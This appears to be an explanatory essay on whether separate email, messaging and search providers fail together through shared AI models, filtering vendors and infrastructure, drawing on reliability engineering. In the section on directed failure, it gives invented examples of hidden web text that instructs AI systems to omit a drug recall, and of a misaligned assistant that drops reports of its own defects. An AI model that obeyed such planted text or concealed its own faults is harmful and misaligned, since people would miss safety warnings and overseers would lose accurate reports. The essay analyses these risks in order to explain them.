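# Do Separate Email, Messaging and Search Providers Fail Together? Shared AI Models and Filtering Vendors

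## What are separate communication providers supposed to protect against?

People and institutions that cannot risk missing a message usually keep more than one way of receiving it. A hospital pharmacist, for example, might read her work email at one provider and her private email at another, talk to colleagues in a messaging app, and search the web with a third company's service. If a manufacturer recalls a contaminated batch of an injectable drug and the hospital's spam filter blocks the notice, she still expects to learn of it from her professional association's email to her private address, a colleague's post in the group chat, or a web search for the dose. She is assuming that whatever blocks the notice in one place will not also block it in the others.

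Official advice rests on a similar assumption. *Set Your PACE* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises organisations to plan four means of communication in order of preference: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The emergency method may be slow and awkward, but it should still work when the other three have failed.

A provider is a company that offers an email, messaging, search or assistant service. A channel is a route by which information reaches a person, including every supplier along the way. The pharmacist can count her providers by looking at her phone, but her channels are harder to count because most of the suppliers behind them aren't named there.

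AI systems now operate on many of these routes. On 10 November 2026, Google began extending AI summaries of long email threads to all adult users of Workspace, its office suite, according to Infobae's *Google amplía Gemini en Gmail* (2026). Clubic's *Gmail : ces deux fonctions IA arrivent chez tous les utilisateurs majeurs* reports that the feature is on by default for personal accounts, except in the European Economic Area, where Gmail's smart features are off by default. According to Digital Matters' guide for marketers, *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (2026), Apple Mail and Yahoo also summarise messages, and Outlook does so when the user asks.

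Some users have handed much more over to AI assistants. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes leaving his inbox to assistants from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which gives him a morning summary of the news and his important mail. At first he still checked the inbox himself, but a few months later he was comfortable giving up control. He is one technology columnist and an enthusiastic early adopter, so his habits are poor evidence about other people's, but they illustrate how a person can stop double-checking once the assistant seems good enough.

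An AI model that filters a person's incoming information may be faulty, manipulated by someone, or misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. In each case, she may miss information without knowing that it existed. Whether using several providers protects her depends on whether they share AI models or filtering vendors.

### The layers of a channel

The table lists the suppliers behind three of the pharmacist's channels, from the assistant on her screen down to the cables. The numbers and letters stand for invented suppliers.

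| Layer | What it does | Work mail | Private mail | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Sorts, summarises and answers questions | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 | Assistant 3 |
| Foundation model | A large AI model, trained on broad data and reused in many products, that produces the assistant's output | Model P | Model P | Model Q |
| Search index | The stored copy of the web from which a search service draws its results | none | none | Index R |
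| Filtering vendor | A company whose software, blocklists or scores decide for other providers what to deliver, quarantine or block | Vendor S | Vendor S | none |
| Host | Runs the servers that hold the mailbox or handle the query | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
| Cloud | Rents out the computers on which hosts run their services | Cloud T | Cloud U | Cloud T |
| Network | Carries the data | Carrier V | Carrier W | Carrier V |

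The channels all have different brands and hosts, but some share other suppliers. Her work and private mailboxes both depend on Vendor S, so a recall sent from an address on that vendor's blocklist reaches neither of them. Both also depend on Model P, and if that model tends to confuse two similar drug names, the confusion will appear in two differently branded assistants. Work mail and web search share a cloud and a carrier, and could fail together. Only private mail and web search have no supplier in common, and she has no easy way of finding that out.

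According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, AI products resemble each other in structure and behaviour because companies keep adopting the same base models, training data and tokenizers (the components that split text into units for a model). Companies do this partly because they prefer systems that others have already proven, and partly because a few large suppliers dominate the market.

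Channels can also share a host even when everything built on it differs. Siegler has assistants from three companies, but all three work from the same inbox. If the mail host rejects a message before delivery, he can't learn about it from any of them.

Telecommunications planners know well that services from separate providers can depend on the same infrastructure. *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (Sledjeski and Bristow, 2025) concludes that many emergency managers and infrastructure operators have "a false sense of varied communications". It draws on a 2024 exercise that the US research organisation MITRE held for more than 200 participants from 70 organisations, and on interviews afterwards. A circuit bought from one telephone company may run over another company's physical lines. Even satellite links depend on ground networks, because they send their traffic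 through ground stations that need electricity and a connection to those networks. They also depend increasingly on cloud services.

### Redundancy and diversity

Engineers distinguish redundancy from diversity, though in everyday speech both are called "having a backup". The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary defines redundancy as the provision of alternative components, "identical or diverse", so that any one of them can perform the function whatever happens to the others. Diversity also requires the components to differ in ways that make them fail under different conditions. It is meant to reduce common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail from one shared cause. If they also fail in the same way, as when two filters quarantine the same message, engineers call it common-mode failure.

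The glossary's examples of useful differences include operating conditions, working principles, design teams, manufacturers and physical methods. A second email brand provides only a different manufacturer, and only for the layers it builds itself. Electropedia's *diverse redundancy* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, uses the broader phrase "different designs or resources". Including resources matters because two services with entirely separate designs may still depend on the same cloud or power supply.

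Hurricane Helene in 2024 provides an example of the second kind of sharing. Sledjeski and Bristow recount that the storm knocked out 74% of the mobile phone sites in western North Carolina, and 90% in some counties. It also damaged the state's backup 800 MHz radio network, which lost connections as the power failed and debris kept crews from refuelling all the generators at its towers. The phone and radio networks were separate, but both needed electricity and passable roads.

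Whether communication channels are independent depends on the failure they are supposed to protect against. Using two mail services on different clouds protects against the failure of one cloud, but a single blocklist error may still affect both.

### Outage, silent error and directed failure

Users notice an outage because the service stops. The phones in North Carolina showed no signal. If the pharmacist's work mail won't load, she knows at once that she is missing something, though not what, so she knows to ring the hospital or open her private account.

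A silent error is a failure that the user does not notice, such as a hidden message, a low ranking or a wrong summary. Gmail's AI Inbox, a view that turns mail into suggested tasks and topics, could cause one. It draws only on the Primary tab, so it never shows mail that Gmail has already sorted under Promotions or Social, according to Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026). This could hide an important message, though the reviewer counts it among the feature's best qualities and is surely right about most mail. Suppose the pharmacist's association sends its recall bulletin with mass-mailing software, and Gmail's older sorting system classifies it as advertising. The AI Inbox would then leave it out. She could still find the bulletin in its tab within seconds, but she would have no reason to look.

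Ranking can produce the same result even when no message is missorted. Thubron's *Google is putting even more AI into Gmail* describes the AI Inbox as promoting messages that the Gemini model rates as important and demoting everything else. Google's signals for who matters include frequent correspondents, saved contacts and relationships inferred from message content, according to NDTV Profit's *Gmail Introduces AI Inbox Feature To Summarise Messages*. Warnings often come from strangers. For example, a manufacturer's safety officer who writes to the pharmacist for the first time is neither a frequent correspondent nor a saved contact.

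A directed failure is a silent error that serves an aim, either the model's own or that of someone who has influenced it. In one invented example, a distributor with unsold stock plants hidden text on web pages, instructing any AI system that processes them to leave out the recall. The pharmacist asks her search assistant about the drug and gets a fluent, accurate answer that doesn't mention the recall. In another invented example, a misaligned assistant drops reports of its own defects from the morning summary. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research group Gradient Institute, describes how such failures could spread, since one adversarial prompt can trigger the same failure in every AI agent that shares the weakness. It cites no actual incident.

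Accidental errors and directed failures look alike to the person on the receiving end, but they differ in what goes missing. Most mail is unimportant, so a filter that errs at random will mostly lose messages nobody needed. Someone steering a model can choose the one message that matters and target the backup as well. Sledjeski and Bristow draw a similar distinction for infrastructure between the random, geographically limited disasters that most emergency plans assume and attacks by a hostile state, which can prepare its access to many systems in advance.

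PACE-type plans handle outages well because people move to the next method when one stops. A silent error gives no signal to move, so people never switch to the backup. The backup helps only if it runs all the time and happens to deliver the missing item unasked, or if the user checks it routinely, a habit Siegler dropped. Planners can treat some silences as signals. Sledjeski and Bristow recommend rules such as "if no message has come from the control centre within so many hours, send someone there". These rules work for messages due at a known time, but drug recalls are not scheduled, and a filter could block one while letting every routine message through.

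### Receiving a warning and corroborating a claim

The pharmacist uses her channels for two purposes, and shared components damage each in a different way. The first is to receive warnings, for which one working channel is enough. If the group chat delivers a recall notice, it doesn't matter that three other channels lost it. The second is to check whether a claim she has heard is true, which she does by comparing channels and treating their agreement as evidence.

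The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 shows the difference between receiving a warning and corroborating it. At 8:07 that morning, the state's emergency agency, which had meant to run an internal drill, told the public that a ballistic missile was inbound. The alert went out over both the broadcast and mobile phone systems, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The federal platform behind such alerts is designed to let officials send one message to many channels at once, as the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* explains. This helps people receive a warning, since a person with the television off still has a phone, but it did not help them corroborate this one. Anyone who saw the message on a phone and turned on the television to check could find the same message there. Both traced back to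 one employee, the only person who believed the threat was real, according to an account given to the Senate Commerce Committee. Even if every part of both channels had worked perfectly, their agreement would not have been evidence of a real missile. The first official denial came by social media after 13 minutes, and the correction over the alerting system took 38.

Suppose that each of two channels loses one warning in ten. If they fail independently, both lose the same warning one time in a hundred. If a single shared filter causes all the losses, both lose the same warning one time in ten, and the second channel adds no protection. The pharmacist is then no worse off than with a single channel, unless having the second one kept her from looking for a better backup.

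For corroboration, the relevant quantity is how much more often a channel confirms true claims than false ones. Suppose each confirms nine in ten true claims and one in ten false ones, and that the claim starts at even odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine for each independent confirmation:

odds after two confirmations = 1 × 9 × 9 = 81 to 1

If both answers come from the same model using the same index, and so always agree, the second answer adds no information and the odds remain 9 to 1. A person who does not know that the providers share these components will still treat the odds as 81 to 1. The second channel then does harm, because it makes her more confident without giving her better evidence. The Gradient Institute writes that in a monoculture, where many users or providers depend on the same component or near-identical ones, "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration".

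A pharmacist who hears of no recall from four channels will tend to conclude that there is none. If all four omit the same recall, she misses the warning and is falsely reassured. Different answers from different providers are weak evidence that they don't share omissions. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that two AI providers recommended different brands but left out the same ones.

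In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a given type, such as hiring, lending or criminal justice decisions. They conclude that this is less problematic than its critics suppose, and they doubt that it raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. Incoming warnings differ from loan decisions, but sharing can be defended here too. If every provider uses one excellent filter that loses one warning in a thousand, the pharmacist is better protected than with two independent filters that each lose one in ten, and so both lose the same warning one time in a hundred. The defence is weaker against directed failure, because anyone who learns to get round the shared filter can get past it at every provider, however good its average performance. For accidental failures, the effect of sharing depends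 on how often each channel fails and on the beta factor, the engineering term for the fraction of those failures that also disable the channel's backups.

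## How do engineers calculate the chance that backups fail together?

When channels fail independently, engineers multiply their chances of failure, as in the earlier example of two channels that each lose one warning in ten. If each channel instead misses one in a hundred, the chance that both miss the same warning is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. With a third independent channel of the same quality, the chance that all three miss it is one in a million.

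For hardware that wears out, this is often good enough, because two pumps seldom wear out in the same hour. But the calculated chance is so small that even a rare shared cause can far exceed it. If something that affects both channels, such as an entry on a shared blocklist, blocks one warning in a thousand, it alone causes ten times as many joint misses as coincidence does.

### The beta factor

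Nuclear engineers needed early on to estimate the probability of failures from a shared cause, because a reactor's safety depends on its backup pumps, valves and generators not all failing at once. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. At about the same time, the reliability engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, which is still the simplest in use.

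The model splits a component's failure probability, p, into two parts. A fraction β of its failures come from a shared cause and disable every backup as well. The rest strike the component alone. Two channels can therefore fail together in two ways: the shared cause occurs, or each channel happens to suffer a failure of its own at the same moment. Adding the two gives

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

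With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the chance that both channels fail together is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. That is about eleven times the chance for independent channels, even though nine in ten failures still affect only one channel.

Adding a third channel lowers the total only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because it shrinks the second term almost to nothing but leaves the first unchanged. Adding more channels cannot bring the total below βp. With only two channels, halving β lowers the total to 0.00059.

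The value of β depends on which channels a person pairs and which failure concerns them. The pharmacist's work and private mailboxes both use Vendor S. If each mailbox loses 1% of its messages and the vendor's blocklist causes 60% of those losses, β is 0.6 and both mailboxes lose the same message about 0.6% of the time. For an outage of Cloud T, which hosts only her work mail, β for the same two mailboxes could be close to zero.

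For larger groups, the beta-factor model can overestimate the chance that every component fails. According to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, the documentation of a reliability program, it assumes that either one component fails alone or the whole group fails. The more detailed alpha-factor model counts how many components each event disabled. Imagine 100 events in which at least one of four mail filters lost a legitimate message. One filter erred in 90 events, two filters in six, three filters in three, and all four in one. A beta-factor calculation would treat all ten shared events as total failures, even though at least one filter delivered the message in nine of them, and so would undervalue the third and fourth filters.

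### Where the value of β comes from

Engineers estimate β from failure records where they have them. If ten of 200 recorded pump failures also disabled the backup pump, β is about 0.05. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the process for American reactors in its guidance on the database of shared-cause failures. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search operators' event reports and equipment failure records for failures with a shared cause, then code them into the database. Analysts use it to estimate the parameters. Shared failures are rare, so analysts usually have to pool records from many plants.

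Analysts must first decide which components could fail together. They look for coupling factors, which are shared features that let one cause affect several components. According to the NRC, the groups they treat as vulnerable usually consist of components similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Two pumps of the same design may have the same flaw. A technician who misreads the manual may misadjust both in one afternoon, and a flood in the pump room stops both, whatever their make.

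The same factors apply to mail. Two filters share a design if they run on the same model, maintenance if one vendor sends both the same faulty update, and an environment if they run in the same data centre. A channel can belong to several such groups at once, with a different β in each. The NRC warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling may also lead analysts to overestimate shared failures.

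A new design may have no records. For such cases, Part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, offers a checklist. An assessor scores factors such as the physical separation of the channels, the differences in their technology, and the training of the people who maintain them, then uses a table to convert the total into a value of β, around 1% for good scores and 5% or 10% for poor ones. These values are based on engineers' experience with industrial equipment, and there is no reason to expect them to fit mail filters or AI assistants.

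Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the beta factor method to redundant software in digital control systems. They stress that analysts must first identify the software-specific mechanisms that can make redundant copies fail together. Communication channels add another difficulty because their failure records include only failures that someone noticed. A β estimated from complaints would mostly reflect outages and miss silent errors.

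### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

A beta factor can account for a supplier that two channels share. It is less clear what to expect of two products with no common supplier, and the question is pressing for software because software does not wear out. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that software failures always come from design faults. A program that fails on one input will fail on it again every time until someone removes the fault. (Some failures look erratic, usually because they depend on a hidden condition, such as the activity of other programs on the same computer.) An identical copy will fail on that input too, so β for the pair is 1. Engineers can still give software a probability of failure because nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive.

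One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have several teams write the same program separately and choose the output by vote. Researchers first proposed it in 1978, but it was used mostly in safety-critical engineering because N versions cost about N times as much as one. People are experimenting with it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

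How well the method works depends on whether separate teams make different mistakes. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what follows if some inputs are harder than others. They considered all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programmers whose programs would fail on x. It measures how difficult the input is, from 0 if every program handles it correctly to 1 if every program fails.

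Now pick two programs from this population at random and give both the input x. The programmers worked separately, so the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall probabilities, average over all the inputs that arrive in use, writing E for the average:

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that definition gives

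P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Simple multiplication would give (E[θ])². The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. If their difficulty varies at all, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Suppose two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and both coins always face the same one. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplication gives 0.25 for two tails. The true figure is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26. It is higher because the coins share a condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

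The gap grows when a few inputs are very hard. Take a population of mail filters, and suppose that 99% of legitimate messages are easy, with θ = 0.001, while 1% are hard, with θ = 0.9. A hard message might be a genuine recall notice from an unknown sender, urgent in tone, with an attachment and a link to click. Phishing emails look much the same. The averages are

E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01

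E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9² ≈ 0.0081

Each of the two filters errs on about 1% of messages. Both err on the same message about 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.01% (1% × 1%) if their errors were independent. This 0.8% is the pair's co-failure rate, the share of cases that every filter in a group gets wrong. When one filter blocks a legitimate message, the other also blocks it about four times in five. Even with ten filters, all ten would block about a third of the hard messages.

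If the pharmacist replaced every shared supplier behind her channels, she would remove the failures that a beta factor describes, but two separately built filters could still flag the same messages as suspicious.

She may be worse off than the averages indicate, because they cover all her mail and she cares most about warnings. If warnings are mostly hard messages, each filter loses nearly 90% of them and about 81% are lost by both, even though each filter is still 99% accurate on her mail as a whole. Littlewood and colleagues similarly point out that software reliability measured in one environment does not carry over to another with different inputs.

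Eckhardt and Lee studied majority voting, which resembles the pharmacist's second use of her channels, corroborating a claim. They had no data on θ, so they tried distributions they thought reasonable. In one of them, almost 99% of inputs caused no failures, and even the hardest inputs caused at most 10% of programs to fail. Majority voting among five versions then cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

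Voting can do harm when most of the population fails on an input, because the majority is then usually wrong. In the mail example, a single filter errs on 0.999% of messages and a vote among three errs on 0.97%. With more filters, the error rate rises towards 1%, slightly worse than using one filter. Someone who asks several AI assistants a hard question and accepts the majority answer may gain as little.

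These formulas give the average chance of failing together across all the pairs of programs that a population could produce. A particular pair can have a lower chance than this average, and two programs whose faults are triggered by different inputs will never fail together. Engineers have to measure a pair's failures to find out how it compares.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether difficulty varies enough to matter in real programs, which was then an open question. Engineers were already relying on multi-version programming. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their results differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used a similar system around Gothenburg, which turned the signals red if the results disagreed.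 Both systems had a device that compared the outputs and a safe state to fall back on, but a person with two mail filters usually has neither.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

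The programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level.

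The common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities, so shared backgrounds may not explain them. Many came from misunderstandings that several people arrived at separately. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, as one would expect if difficulty lies partly in the problem. AI models could share misunderstandings in the same way, and researchers have since measured how often models from different companies err together.

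The experiment drew years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that the students had not followed a proper N-version process. They argued that strict development standards and thorough testing would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also thought the problem was too small to leave much room for diversity, since its specification was only six pages long. In their own UCLA experiment, which produced six programs in six programming languages, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

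Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' experiments that had published failure rates. Their specification was short because it described only what the program should do, while UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to differ. Even if identical faults are rare, a backup doesn't help when both programs fail on the same input, and in the 27 programs many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA team had not tested for such failures.

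Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the central statistical point. Their critics' strongest evidence was a count of faults, which cannot show whether failures are independent. A later experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also supports Knight and Leveson. David Eckhardt of NASA led the experiment, which used 20 programs from four universities, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to the *Reply*, the programmers followed a method close to UCLA's, and the results again contradicted independence.

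Mark Joseph, one of the critics, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several programs make similar errors, so different errors on the same input should not count as a failure. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it produces no result when it should. Joseph is right about the pharmacist's dose checks, because if two assistants give her different wrong doses, she can see that they disagree and check further. But if two filters discard a recall notice, she doesn't get it even if their reasons differ, so Knight and Leveson are right about recalls.

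Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. By their figures, a single program failed on about 0.07% of inputs and a vote among three failed on about 0.004%, some 17 times less often. Multiplying the failure rates, which assumes that programs fail independently, would have predicted a much larger improvement, with the vote failing on roughly 0.00015% of inputs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied, and student programs of a few hundred lines are quite different from a modern mail filter.

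Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that two programs are independent enough for life-critical systems, because joint failures would be too rare to observe at the extreme reliability those systems require. Even the modest figure at the start of this section would take many tests to confirm. To be 95% confident that two channels jointly miss no more than one warning in 10,000, a tester would have to send about 30,000 test warnings and see no joint misses.

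### Making programs differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population, in which the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption and let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B. Each input then has two difficulties, θA and θB, and the formula becomes

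P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the mail filter example, suppose that filter A scores the wording of a message, and the same 1% of messages as before are hard for it. Filter B looks only at the sender's record, and a different 1% are hard for it, such as routine notes from newly registered addresses. Each filter still errs on about 1% of messages. A message that is hard for one is easy for the other, so both fail on it with probability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. Averaged over all messages, the co-failure rate is about 0.002%, compared with 0.01% from multiplying the two error rates and 0.8% for two filters of the same kind.

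The result is sensitive to how many messages are hard for both filters. If a tenth of filter A's hard messages are also hard for filter B, the co-failure rate rises to about 0.08%, eight times the rate for independent filters. The pair does better than independent filters only if the overlap is below about one hard message in a hundred. A recall notice from a first-time sender could easily be hard for both, since its wording and sender both look suspicious. It is reasonable to expect different methods to help, but unwise to count on a negative covariance.

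The best way to allocate different methods among channels depends on how many channels must work. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal allocation for certain systems that need only one working channel, as the pharmacist does when she waits for a warning. For systems that need two out of three channels to be right, as in a majority vote, they found no simple rule that engineers could rely on in practice.

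Nuclear regulators have to decide how backups should differ. NUREG/CR-7007, a 2010 report for the NRC on digital control systems, sorts the possible differences into seven categories. The table gives each a rough counterpart in mail or search.

| Category | What differs in a reactor's control system | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The technology, such as analogue circuits beside digital ones | A fixed list of trusted senders beside an AI filter |
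| Equipment manufacturer | The company that makes the equipment | The company that builds the filter |
| Logic processing equipment | The processors and the connections between them | The computers on which the filter runs |
| Function | The action that makes the reactor safe, such as inserting control rods or injecting a neutron absorber | Delivering a notice by mail or publishing it on a recall list |
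| Life cycle | The people who design, manage and test the system | Separate development and testing teams |
| Signal | The physical quantity that sensors measure, such as temperature or pressure | The wording of a message or its sender's record |
| Logic | The algorithms, timing and programming languages | The filtering algorithm or foundation model |

Some of these differences matter much more than others. UCLA's six programs were written in six languages, which counts as a difference in logic, but Knight and Leveson thought the programs were nearly identical because the specification had prescribed the algorithms and the remaining differences were mostly syntax. In the mail example, the improvement comes from a difference in signal, because the two filters look at different evidence.

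Programs can also become less diverse after they go into use. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood study how debugging, which makes each version more reliable, may also make the versions more alike. Two teams that debug against the same test cases will tend to remove the same faults and leave the same ones behind. The same could happen to filter makers who correct their products using the same collection of user complaints.

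### When someone chooses the failure

All these models assume that nobody triggers faults deliberately. Eckhardt and Lee's model draws inputs at random from a fixed distribution. In the mail example, two filters of the same kind both lose a hard message with probability 0.81. Their co-failure rate across all mail is as low as 0.0081 only because hard messages make up 1% of the mail.

Someone who wants to hide a particular message can make it harder for filters to classify correctly. Suppose the distributor in the earlier example arranges for hundreds of false spam reports against the manufacturer's address before the recall goes out, instead of planting hidden text. If this moves the recall message from the easy 99% into the hard 1%, its chance of disappearing from both mailboxes rises from one in a million to 81%. Because he needs to move only that one message, the filters' error rates across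 all mail hardly change, and a test on ordinary messages would not reveal what he had done.

He can also do better than 81%, because θ describes a population of filters and he faces only two. With an account at each provider, he can try variations until one gets a test message blocked at both. If the filters behave consistently, the same trick will keep working until somebody changes one of them. Filters that use different evidence make this harder, since he may need one trick for the wording and another for the sender's record. The effort needed to beat both filters then protects the pharmacist, but a covariance calculated from ordinary mail does not measure that effort.

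The same problem arises if the aim is the model's own. Suppose one misaligned model serves two assistants and drops only reports of its own defects. The assistants might rarely fail together on anything else, since they draw on different mail and different searches. A β estimated from those other failures could be close to zero, even though β for the defect reports would be 1.

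## Which assistants and search services run on the same models and indexes?

Companies sometimes announce whose AI models their products use, so outsiders can partly check whether two assistants share one. At the end of 2026, the largest mail and phone providers do not all depend on the same model. Google uses its own Gemini models in Gmail, Yahoo built its answer engine on Anthropic's Claude, and Apple trains its own models with help from Gemini. Web search is more concentrated, because several competing services take most of their results from Microsoft's Bing. Companies disclose least about the models that block messages, the models most likely to stop a drug recall from reaching the pharmacist.

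### Five grades of sharing

Two products described as "using the same AI" may share a lot or only a little. The table lists five levels of sharing, starting with the one most likely to cause the same silent error in both products.

| Grade | What the products have in common | Would they stop together? | Would they make the same errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hosted model | Both send requests to one model on one supplier's servers | Yes, if the supplier's service stops | Very likely, given the same input |
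| Fine-tuned copy | Both models start from the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and one gets further training | Only if they also share a host or cloud | Likely, except where the further training changed the behaviour |
| Distilled model | One company trained its model on the other model's outputs | Only if they also share a host or cloud | Possibly, on matters those outputs covered |
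| Overlapping training data | Both models learned from many of the same web pages and books | Only if they also share a host or cloud | Sometimes, for example where those pages are wrong |
| Shared cloud only | Both companies rent computers from the same cloud | Yes, if that cloud fails | No more often than unrelated products |

The order would be different for outages, because two unrelated models hosted on the same cloud can go down together, while a fine-tuned copy on its own servers keeps working when the original goes down.

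Products that run on the same hosted model can still give different answers, because each company adds its own instructions and data. Different answers are therefore not proof that two products use different models.

The model's role also matters. A model that blocks messages determines which ones reach the user, while one that ranks them determines which ones she is likely to see. She can more easily skip summaries and answers, as long as she can still find the original messages.

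### Gmail

Google's models do all of these jobs in Gmail, and users have the least control over blocking. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024), a product manager at Google, describes a large language model that Google trained on phishing, malware and spam. Wen credits this model with blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. When Gmail's older defences flag a risky message, a second model evaluates hundreds of signals and determines the response. Wen does not say whether either model belongs to the Gemini family.

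Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* claims that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. These figures measure how much bad mail the filter catches, but the pharmacist would need to know how often it mistakes a genuine warning for bad mail. A filter with a high catch rate can still make many such mistakes.

Google introduced the AI Inbox in January 2026 in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. TechRepublic's *Gmail Enters the Gemini Era With AI-Powered Inbox Overhaul* reports that the AI Inbox ranks mail that has passed the filter, instead of listing it purely by date. Information Age's *Get ready for Gmail's AI Inbox* describes a test version in which users saw no individual emails. Google has reportedly confirmed that users will be able to turn the view off.

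Google first offered the AI Inbox to a small group. By May 2026, Ultra subscribers had it and some business customers had a preview. Kim (2026) announced its extension to two more paid plans in the United States in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*. Messages that the AI Inbox demotes stay in the mailbox.

Since April 2026, business users have also been able to type a question about their mail into Gmail's search bar and get a written answer, as Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026) explains. Kim describes a spoken version called Gmail Live.

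Gemini powers many of these features, so one is a poor check on another. If the AI Inbox leaves out the recall notice and the pharmacist then asks Gmail whether anyone has written about the drug's safety, a related model processes the same mailbox and may omit the notice too. Searching for the drug's name would be a better check, because a keyword search matches the word without assessing whether the message is important.

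Google's web search also uses Gemini to write its AI answers. A hospital that relies on Google for both mail and search therefore uses the same family of models for both, although the models draw on the mailbox in one case and the web in the other.

### Apple's models and Gemini

Apple's case is harder to grade because Apple and Google have described their arrangement in different ways. The companies announced in a joint statement on 12 January 2026 that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026).

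In June 2026, Apple presented that generation, a family of five models that serve Siri in iOS 27. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, told reporters afterward that Apple's system contains "none" of the Google Assistant. *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (Miller, 2026) and *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (MacRumors, 2026) both quote his explanation. He said that Apple doesn't use the Gemini app's code, the models Google deploys to its customers, or the infrastructure on which Google deploys them. He also said that Siri's knowledge base isn't built on Google Search.

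If Federighi is right, Siri and Google's own products do not share a hosted model. An outage of Google's public Gemini service should leave Siri running, and a faulty update to that service should not change Siri's answers. There is good reason to accept this part of Apple's account, because Apple built the system and its executives made specific public statements about it.

But the denial does not settle where Apple's models came from. If the two companies had adapted a version of Gemini for Apple alone, Federighi could still truthfully say that Apple used none of the models Google deploys to its customers. In the research post introducing the models, Apple describes them as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and says all five "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them for different tasks. The post does not explain where that foundation came from or mention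 Gemini.

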